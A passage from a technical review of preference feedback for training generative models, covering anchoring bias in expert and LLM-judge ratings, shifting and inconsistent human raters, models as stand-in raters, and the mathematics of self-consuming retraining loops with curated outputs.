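Experts can be influenced too. In *The LLM Effect* by Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), four policy experts assigned topics to interviews about AI policy in India. They agreed with 44.0% of a language model's topic labels when they worked alone and 71.4% when they saw the labels first. The suggestions more than doubled their speed, whereas the people in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues were no faster with help. Four experts are too few to show how common or how large the effect is. Neither study asked people to compare two answers, and suggestions may matter less when the choice is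 that simple. A developer can test this by withholding suggestions on a random share of comparisons.

Earlier scores have a similar effect on AI judges. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight language models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts contained only the task, the text and the scoring guide. Others also described the text as a revision and included an attempt number and an earlier score, drawn at random from values below 4.

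Across 192,000 attempted evaluations, the added details lowered the average score from seven of the eight judges. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell the most, by 0.71 points, and GPT-4.1's fell by 0.41. With a pass mark of 4, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the number, because the prompts added several details at once. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may respond differently.

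Moving towards an earlier score can be reasonable, since real scores usually carry some information. These scores carried none, but nothing in the prompt indicated that. The jurors in Navarro and colleagues' thought experiment had the same difficulty, because they could not tell how much of a neighbour's vote was new evidence.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on 219 real messages that people had classified. Adding a wrong earlier label to the prompt cut its accuracy from 76% to 68%. An instruction to disregard such details removed the estimated loss in this task but did not help in a scoring task. The most direct remedy is to leave earlier scores out of the prompt. Running the same judge on the same texts with and without earlier scores shows whether they affect its judgements.

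### Changing raters and closer contests

Even independent raters can change over time. Bai and colleagues warn that their pool of raters changed during the project and that its quality probably improved. They discouraged raters from repeating the same conversations, so experienced raters may have moved on to more unusual ones. When Bai and colleagues repeated an earlier comparison of models, the gaps were smaller. They attribute this mainly to a change in how the models generated text, but suggest that the raters or their expectations may also have changed.

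Nie and colleagues also revised the questions they asked raters in response to user feedback, new features and failures they had noticed. They always kept two questions, one on whether a response refused a reasonable request and one on whether it repeated a stock phrase. Keeping the same questions makes rounds easier to compare, but raters still answer them about different outputs.

This makes changes in the data hard to interpret. In Meta's weekly batches for Llama 2, the share of pairs that raters found nearly equal rose sharply. Anthropic's final reward model predicted 74% of choices in the first dataset, 70% in the second and 67% in the third. Both companies' explanation is that better models produce pairs of good answers, which are harder to tell apart. Raters might also have become less consistent, but the companies' explanation is simpler. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best possible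 predictor is right 74% of the time if every pair has a reward gap of 1.05 points, and 67% if the gap is 0.71. A moderate narrowing of the gaps could therefore explain the whole decline in accuracy without any change in the raters.

Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, looked more directly for shifting standards. They used data from 50 people who had continuously rated AI agents' behaviour as the agents learned three games, for five minutes in one game and ten in each of the others. They suspected that people reward exploration at first but later expect the agent to pursue the goal. They plotted short clips of play so that similar behaviour appeared close together, and found that the same person often gave similar clips very different ratings.

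This is weak evidence that raters' standards shifted, because the plots do not show when each rating was given, and careless or delayed ratings would produce the same scatter. Ji and Chen do not report how much the standards shifted, and the pattern was less clear in the simplest game.

Their remedy is still sensible. They compare only clips from the same five-second window, in which a person's standards have little time to change, and treat small differences in rating as ties. The ten clips in each window yield 45 comparisons, but these come from only ten ratings and are far from independent.

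Pairwise comparisons also remove the effect of one kind of drift. If a rater becomes stricter and marks every answer down by the same amount, the choice between two answers stays the same. Comparisons do not help if the rater starts to care more about accuracy and less about tone, because that can change which answer wins.

### How far a chain can fall behind

A chain always needs time to catch up with a change in standards. At any moment, its target is the stationary distribution that it would eventually reach if standards stopped changing. Let the error be the largest difference between the probabilities that the chain and the target give to any set of outputs. Suppose each step removes at least a share 1 − c of the error, after which the target moves by at most δ. Then

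new error ≤ c · (old error) + δ

An error of δ/(1 − c) can persist, because c · δ/(1 − c) + δ equals δ/(1 − c). Larger errors must shrink towards this value, and smaller errors can never exceed it. If each step removes 5% of the error and the target moves by 0.01, then c = 0.95 and the error can settle as high as 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. A chain might then spend 40% of its time on an answer that should get 60% by current standards, even though those standards move by only one percentage point per step.

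The error gets this large only if standards keep moving in the same direction. If the chain starts without error and the target share of answer A rises by one point per step, the chain can be 19 points behind after 60 steps. If the target instead alternates between rising and falling by one point, the error settles at about half a point. If each one-point move is up or down at random, the typical error is about three points.

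Fast chains stay close to the raters' preferences as those preferences change. The two-answer Barker chain that closed 32% of the gap with each choice would lag by at most about three percentage points. In the example where the model wrote the better answer only once in 1,000 drafts, each step closes about 0.2% of the gap. The formula then gives an upper limit of 5 on the error, which is useless because the error can never exceed 1.

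Developers who keep all their old data can end up with a reward that lags behind raters' current standards. Suppose they collect equally large batches every week and fit a reward to the average standard over all of them. After n batches, this average is (n − 1)/2 weeks old. With 14 batches the lag is 6.5 weeks, and it keeps growing as collection continues. If standards move by 0.01 a week, the error reaches 0.2 after 41 batches. Making later batches larger or using only the latest data reduces the lag, but using less data makes the estimates noisier.

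As in the pilot study with fish, running several chains at once does not reveal drift, because the chains can all drift together. A better check is to include a fixed set of comparisons in every batch. If the win rates on these pairs change, the raters or their instructions must have changed, since the candidates have not. Comparing the judgements of people who took part in both batches shows whether individuals changed their minds or the pool of raters changed. With 1,000 independent judgements in each of two batches, a developer would usually detect a shift of six percentage points in the win rate but would probably miss a shift of one.

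### Answers without a settled opinion

Some raters may not have a standard that could shift. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that preference data include answers from people who have no real opinion, or who form one on the spot from whatever stands out. They compared ratings that the same person gave to very similar items within each of two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. They counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if the two differed by at least 15 points on a scale of up to 100. In PRISM, 19.9% of pairs were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 35.7% were.

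The second figure probably overstates the problem. The PluriHarms analysis used only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that four pairs differed in how harmful they were, so a careful rater should have scored those prompts differently. In the three pairs that differed only in wording, 29% of the ratings were more than 15 points apart and 17% more than 30 points apart. One person gave the maximum harm score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, but 0 to an equivalent request with different technical wording.

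In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistent cases involved the same prompt and response. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as answers without a real opinion. That percentage applies only to cases already selected for inconsistency, not to ratings in general. The "Hello" example shows that unstable ratings don't always matter, since hardly anyone would mind what score a routine greeting received.

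Random answers would make preferences look weaker without reversing them. If 80% of people with a settled opinion prefer A to B, and 30% of all choices are coin tosses, raters choose A 71% of the time. The odds of choosing A fall from 4 to 1 to about 2.4 to 1, as if raters had lower sharpness. But people without an opinion may instead follow a cue, such as length or a confident tone, and then the reward model learns to give higher scores to outputs with that cue.

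Ghafouri and colleagues found signs that raters' inconsistency is not just random noise. In PluriHarms, people with below-average inconsistency gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the rest, and removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The link between consistency and higher ratings could come partly from how people use the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering out the most inconsistent raters would produce better reward models.

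These datasets contain ratings, and choosing between two answers may be easier. A developer could check this by repeating some comparisons with the order reversed or the question reworded, which extends the test that Saravanan and colleagues propose for distinguishing lasting disagreement from indecision. Repeating some comparisons later in the same session and others after several weeks would also distinguish unsettled opinions from drift, because unsettled raters contradict themselves after either interval, while raters whose standards are drifting do so mainly after the longer one.

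### Models as stand-in raters

Language models are cheaper than people and can answer the same question thousands of times. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) train a preference model on public datasets and use it to judge the new outputs because, they argue, open-source developers usually cannot afford to collect human feedback in every round.

Using a model as the rater removes fatigue and shifting standards, but all the labels then share the same errors. Under the formula for correlated labels, 10,000 labels from one rater, with a correlation of 0.05 between them, would carry only as much information as about 20 independent labels. A model trained on many people's choices differs from one person picked at random, but collecting more of its labels still does not reduce the errors they share.

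Nie and colleagues encountered such errors in version 12 of their chatbot. On prompts from users, their reward model scored the new version's responses higher than the old version's 70.7% of the time, which is unusually high, but on prompts from internal testers it did so only 43.7% of the time. When real users tried the new version, a measure of their engagement fell by 2.9%. The researchers now treat a large gap between the two kinds of prompt, or a win rate above 65%, as a warning. One failed release is weak evidence for an exact threshold, but comparing results on separate sets of prompts takes little effort.

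*Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo* tests stand-in raters by comparing whole distributions. GPT-4 filled in missing numbers and also repeatedly chose which of two colour codes better matched a word. It completed four chains of 500 choices for each of six words, including "lemon" and "lavender". The researchers compared the results with the averaged slider chains that Harrison and colleagues had collected from people.

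They divided the range of colours into 1,800 cells and measured how much the two distributions overlapped, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. GPT-4's choice chains scored between 0.81 for lavender and 0.98 for grass. For most words, the chains were still closer to the human distributions than the colours GPT-4 gave when asked directly. For four of the six words, the chains' peaks were also closer to the human peaks than the direct answers' peaks were.

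The poor scores partly reflect how few samples there were for so many cells. If people and GPT-4 had exactly the same distribution, spread evenly over 500 cells, two sets of 500 independent draws would still score about 0.4 on the squared version of the measure, the one the researchers define. Successive states of a chain are correlated, and if each set carried only as much information as 50 independent draws, the score would be about 0.9. Narrower colour categories would give lower scores. Without knowing how much the samples vary by chance, we cannot tell how different GPT-4 and people are.

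The comparison was also uneven because people saw the colours, while GPT-4 was given only numbers. In addition, averaging several people's slider settings makes the human distribution narrower than any one person's, and GPT-4's chains had no similar averaging.

A fairer test would split the human chains into two halves and measure the distance between them on the same grid. If, with samples of equal size, GPT-4 is about as far from each half as the halves are from each other, the test gives no reason to reject it as a stand-in for human raters on this task. If it is much further away, adding more GPT-4 chains will only make the estimate of that difference more precise.

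## Retraining on chosen outputs: when a loop maximises instead of sampling

Human choices shape later candidates more directly when a developer skips the reward model and trains the next model on the chosen outputs. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each prompt, and users can request a larger version of the one they like. The public dataset JourneyDB contains these enlarged pictures, so a model trained on it learns from another model's outputs after people have filtered them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens if this cycle repeats.

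### How the preference compounds

In their loop, a model generates K outputs and a person picks one. The pick follows the Bradley–Terry rule extended to K options, so each output's probability of being picked is its f divided by the sum of f over all K. The next model trains only on the picks and, in the idealised theory, reproduces their distribution exactly.

Let pₜ(x) be the probability that the model produces x in round t, and let cₜ be the average of f over everything it produces in that round. On average, x fills K · pₜ(x) of the K places. When K is large, the K values of f add up to about K · cₜ, so each copy of x wins with probability f(x)/(K · cₜ). Multiplying the two gives

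pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · f(x) / cₜ

Each round multiplies an output's probability by f, its exponentiated reward, and then rescales. After t rounds, the model's distribution is proportional to p₀ · f^t, where p₀ is the starting model's distribution.

The first round gives the same distribution as a choice chain whose drafts come from a fixed model. Each further round adds one to the exponent, as if the raters were becoming sharper. Ferbach and colleagues note that t rounds are equivalent to preference training with a penalty weight of 1/t.

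The table shows how often answer A appears if A and B start out equally common and raters prefer A by 1.5 to 1. For the chain, a round is a single choice.

| Rounds | Choice chain | Retraining, K = 2 | Retraining, K = 4 | Retraining, large K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 55% | 58% | 60% |
| 5 | 60% | 74% | 82% | 88% |
| 10 | 60% | 89% | 96% | 98% |

In the chain, the odds stay at 1.5 to 1 however long it runs. With large K, ten rounds of retraining raise them to 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1. The raters behave identically in both cases. The odds differ because the computer running the chain keeps proposing B at the same rate, whereas in the loop each success for A makes B rarer among the next round's candidates.

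Small values of K slow this down but don't change the final result. Ferbach and colleagues prove that, for any K of at least 2, the average of f rises every round until only the highest-rated outputs remain, provided the starting model sometimes produces them. Outputs that tie for the highest rating keep their original proportions. The loop cannot add outputs that the starting model never produces, because it only multiplies existing probabilities.

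Repeated preference training can compound in the same way. If a developer resets the reference model to the latest version after every round, the penalty limits how far the model moves in each round but not how far it moves in total, and the exponents add up. Penalising departures from the original model in every round avoids this.

Ferbach and colleagues illustrated the theorem using a computer program instead of human raters. Their image generator was first trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. In each round it produced 50,000 images, and the program selected 2,500 to keep. When the reward was a classifier's estimate of how likely an image was to show an aeroplane, nearly all the generator's images showed aeroplanes after ten rounds.

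A second reward was the classifier's confidence in its answer, whatever the class. The classes still became increasingly uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some than others. Similarly, people who always picked the sharpest picture could end up with a model that draws only subjects that are easy to draw sharply, although they never expressed a preference about subjects.

### What reference data prevents, and what it costs

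Developers can counter the collapse by adding some data from a fixed source, such as real images or the original model, to every round of training. If this reference data makes up a share α of the total, the update for large K becomes

pₜ₊₁(x) = α · p_ref(x) + (1 − α) · pₜ(x) · f(x) / cₜ

No output's share can then fall below α · p_ref(x), but a small α leaves little diversity. If the reference data contain A and B equally often and raters prefer A by 1.5 to 1, A's long-run share is 98.5% with 1% reference data, 87% with 10%, 59% with 50% and 51% with 90%. The 59% is close to the chain's 60% only by coincidence, since with a preference of 4 to 1, A's share is 70% with 50% reference data and 80% in a chain.

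Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, derive a formula for the final distribution when K is large. It has a simple interpretation. Reference data that entered k rounds ago have since gone through k rounds of selection, each of which multiplied the share of x by (1 − α) · f(x)/c, where c is the final average of f. Adding up the contributions from all past rounds gives

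p(x) = α · p_ref(x) / (1 − (1 − α) · f(x)/c)

When people choose among a limited number of candidates, K, the loop provably converges to a single distribution from any starting point if the share of reference data, α, is greater than (K − 1)/K. The share must be more than half when people choose between two outputs and more than three quarters when they choose among four.

If two models differ in a small share d of their outputs, matching sets of K outputs from the two models differ at most K · d of the time, and so do the picks. Retraining keeps a share 1 − α of that difference. Each round therefore multiplies the distance between the models by at most K · (1 − α), which is below 1 when α exceeds the threshold.

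This is a worst-case argument, and much less reference data may be enough. For very large K, Zhao and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the loop converges with any positive share of reference data, as long as the reference source already produces the highest-rated outputs. It is an open question whether loops with small K always converge below the threshold.

Reference data also make the result less sensitive to errors in the reward. Without them, an arbitrarily small change in rewards can move the entire final distribution from one output to another. The theorem doesn't cover how quickly this happens, though. Two equally common outputs whose rewards differ by 0.001 would need about 4,600 rounds of retraining to reach odds of 99 to 1, so a developer would be unlikely to see the shift.

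Reference data make the loop more stable but lower the average reward, because they keep reintroducing outputs that raters like less. In the CIFAR-10 simulation with two thirds real data, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the average reward rose at first but then levelled off. Any faults in the reference data also return every round.

Collecting the data costs money too. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) assigned each CIFAR-10 class a price per image and required each of four expensive classes to make up at least 8% of the output. When reference data balanced evenly across the classes made up half the training set, it cost 41,000 units a round and left all four classes below 8%. Raising its share to 80% met the target but cost 65,600 units a round.

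Their own method needed only 33% reference data, with the generator's own outputs supplying the rest, and cost about 44,000. It relies on the floor of α · p_ref(x). To be guaranteed 8% of the output, a class has to make up 0.08/0.33, or 24%, of the reference data, so the four expensive classes take up nearly all of it.

### Raters who belong to different camps

The calculations so far assume one shared f. Later papers relax this assumption, but their predictions depend heavily on how they represent disagreement, and none of them ran the loop with human raters.

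Zhao and colleagues add random variation in taste to each candidate's reward. For large K, only the average of the exponentiated reward matters, so the loop still collapses onto the output with the highest average. For example, suppose the exponentiated reward is 4 for A and 1 for B among 60% of raters, and the reverse among the other 40%. The averages are 2.8 for A and 2.2 for B, so A's odds grow by 27% a round until B disappears. Zhao and colleagues prove this result but do not test it in simulations.

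Its weak point is that the variation is independent for each candidate, as if a different person had scored each one. In reality, someone who loves A and dislikes B brings both opinions to the same choice. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, have one group's preferences determine the whole choice, with the group drawn at random each time. In the same example with large K, the mix is stable when A's average growth factor is 1, or

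0.6 · 4/(1 + 3p) + 0.4 · 1/(4 − 3p) = 1

Here p is A's share, and the denominators are the average values that the two groups place on the model's outputs. The solution is p = 2/3, so B keeps a third of the output even without reference data. When B is rare, its supporters can still find it among many candidates and pick it far more often than its share of the output, which stops it from disappearing.

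This protection depends on how many candidates people see. The next table gives B's long-run share for minorities of different sizes, with the same 4 to 1 preferences.

| Raters who prefer B | Choice chain | Retraining, K = 2 | Retraining, large K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 44% | 0% | 33% |
| 30% | 38% | 0% | 17% |
| 20% | 32% | 0% | 0% |

With only two candidates, a minority with equally strong preferences always loses. When B is rare, its supporters mostly see two copies of A and have to pick one. More generally, suppose a group makes up a share q of the raters and always picks its favourite when it can. If the favourite makes up a small share p of the outputs, it appears in a fraction of about Kp of the sets, and the group picks it in a share q of those. The favourite's new share is then about qKp, which is larger than p only if q is greater than 1/K. Since developers often ask raters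 to compare pairs, the reassuring large-K result may not apply to loops built on such data.

The theorem by Falahati and colleagues applies when K is large and assumes that outputs outside the two groups' favourite regions become rarer in every round. If each group cares much less for the other's favourites than for its own, the final shares of the two favourites approach the groups' shares of the choices. Falahati and colleagues show that this split is also a weighted Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for dividing gains fairly. But they compare it only with other mixtures of the two favourites, not with a compromise that both groups might prefer.

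A good enough compromise makes the loop collapse after all. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and everyone values a third answer, C, at 3. When A and B are equally common, their average value is 2.5 for both groups, so C's share grows by 20% a round until it takes over. If everyone valued C at 2, its share would shrink by 20% a round instead. Falahati and colleagues saw a similar switch in a simulation with two preferred points on a plane. The model kept both peaks when the points were far apart and merged them when they were less than about 2 units apart.

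Their CIFAR-10 simulations are less encouraging for minority preferences. With two equally common preferences, the output had as much variety as three equally common classes. With a 30 to 70 split, it had barely more variety than a single class. Output split 30 to 70 between two classes would score 0.61 on their measure of variety, but the actual score was 0.036. If only two classes remained, the smaller one made up less than 1% of the output. Finite samples and imperfect training may have eliminated the minority where the idealised theory would have preserved it.

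They also trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on texts chosen by two simulated groups that preferred different lengths. The further apart the preferred lengths were, the more varied the model's output remained.

### An owner and the public

Two parties may also filter the same data in turn. A company keeps the outputs that suit it, trains on them and releases the model. Users then share the outputs they like, which later become training data. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026; first version November 2025) analyses this arrangement.

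Their theorems predict collapse onto the two parties' favourites if these are identical. If the favourites partly overlap, only the overlap survives. If the parties share none, the owner determines which outputs survive and the public only chooses among those.

The last prediction depends on how the public's choices enter training. If all the data went through both selections with large K, each round would multiply an output's probability by the owner's f and the public's f. The order of multiplication doesn't matter, so the owner would gain nothing by choosing first. Suppose the owner's f is 4, 1 and 3 for outputs X, Y and Z, and the public's f is 1, 4 and 3. The products are 4, 4 and 9, so the loop would converge to the compromise Z, whereas the theorem predicts X. The owner's advantage must come from something else, such as the model training directly on the owner's picks while the public's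 picks only join a growing pool of data.

A simulation on a plane, where each party preferred a different circular region, ended in the owner's region, as the theorem predicts. A GPT-2 simulation is harder to interpret because the paper gives the owner's preferred text length as one to three words in one place and three to four in another. The public preferred five or six words, and the model's outputs settled at around four. That is a compromise if the owner preferred one to three words, but it favours the owner if the range was three to four.

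Falahati and colleagues also present an impossibility theorem, but they word it too broadly. They state that no loop based on Bradley–Terry choices can preserve what only one party likes, treat both parties equally and give the same result from every starting point. Yet in the earlier two-answer example with large K, if one of two equally large groups is chosen at random to make each pick, the loop ends with half A and half B from any start that includes both, which meets all three requirements. Alternating at random allows an output to survive by pleasing one party, whereas filtering in turn requires it to please both.

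### Models that learn from each other

Training data often include outputs from other companies' models. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) study two models that train on real data and on both models' outputs, some of which people have selected. They prove that with enough real data, the pair converges to a single stable point wherever it starts. The proof requires conditions on the training loss, including a strong form of convexity, that neural networks generally do not satisfy.

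Their more surprising result is that adding human-selected data can make a model worse by its own raters' standards. For example, selection might make a model's captions one unit more accurate but one unit less vivid. An image model then trains on those captions, and the caption model trains on the resulting images. If each unit of lost vividness ends up reducing the captions' accuracy by 1.5 units, accuracy changes by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 units overall.

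Zhang and colleagues give a similar numerical example with the same net effect, but repeated retraining would never reach its stable point. In one direction, a full cycle through both models multiplies any deviation from that point by −1.64, so the models would swing from one side of it to the other, moving further away each time.

Their CIFAR-10 simulation is better evidence. One model's simulated raters preferred warm colours and the other's preferred cool ones. In each round, each model trained on 4,000 real images and 4,000 selected ones. The researchers then gave the warm-colour model 2,000 more selected images. Its reward rose when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the other model, but fell when the share was larger, because many of the added images then reflected the opposite preference. Developers who buy or scrape "human-approved" outputs therefore need to know who approved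 them.

### Preferences that follow the model

In all these loops, each rater's preferences stay fixed, but Wei and colleagues let the model influence those preferences. Each output has a set of features, and raters give each feature a weight. After every round, the weights move a small step towards the average features of the model's latest outputs. The earlier limit on how far a chain can fall behind assumed that standards move independently, but here they move towards what the model already produces.

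This can create a preference where none existed. Suppose A and B have no features in common, raters like them equally, and the model happens to produce A 55% of the time. With fixed preferences, the split would stay at 55 to 45. If the raters' weights move 1% of the way each round, A's lead makes raters like it slightly more, which increases its lead. With the sharpness that Wei and colleagues use in their main simulations and a large K, A makes up more than 99% of the output after 27 rounds. If B had started at 55%, it would have passed 99% instead.

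Wei and colleagues prove that, without reference data, the loop can settle on any single output, with the raters' preferences matching it. Their theorem guarantees this only if that output already makes up at least three quarters of what the model produces and the raters' preferences are already close to its features. These conditions are narrower than their description of the result as lock-in by whichever output has an initial advantage.

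They also prove that, with enough reference data, the loop reaches the same final state from any start. The theorem requires more than 83% of the training data to be reference data, even for raters who choose almost at random. At the sharpness used in the main simulations, it allows fewer than one selected output per ten billion training examples.

Wei and colleagues argue that preferences do move, citing experiments in which biased AI writing assistants shifted users' opinions. They have no human data on how quickly raters' preferences would follow a model over many rounds of selection, and that speed determines whether lock-in would take months or decades.

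Their simulations do not isolate the effect of changing preferences either. When the simulated raters strongly preferred aeroplanes at the start, more than 95% of the images showed aeroplanes after 20 rounds, and when they preferred cats at the start, the output shifted towards cats. Fixed preferences would have produced the same collapse. In another pair of runs, 90% of the training data consisted of real images balanced across the ten classes, and the output stayed nearly balanced for both initial preferences. But with that mix, each class makes up between 9% and 19% of the training data, so a model that reproduced its training data would have stayed close to balanced whatever the raters preferred.
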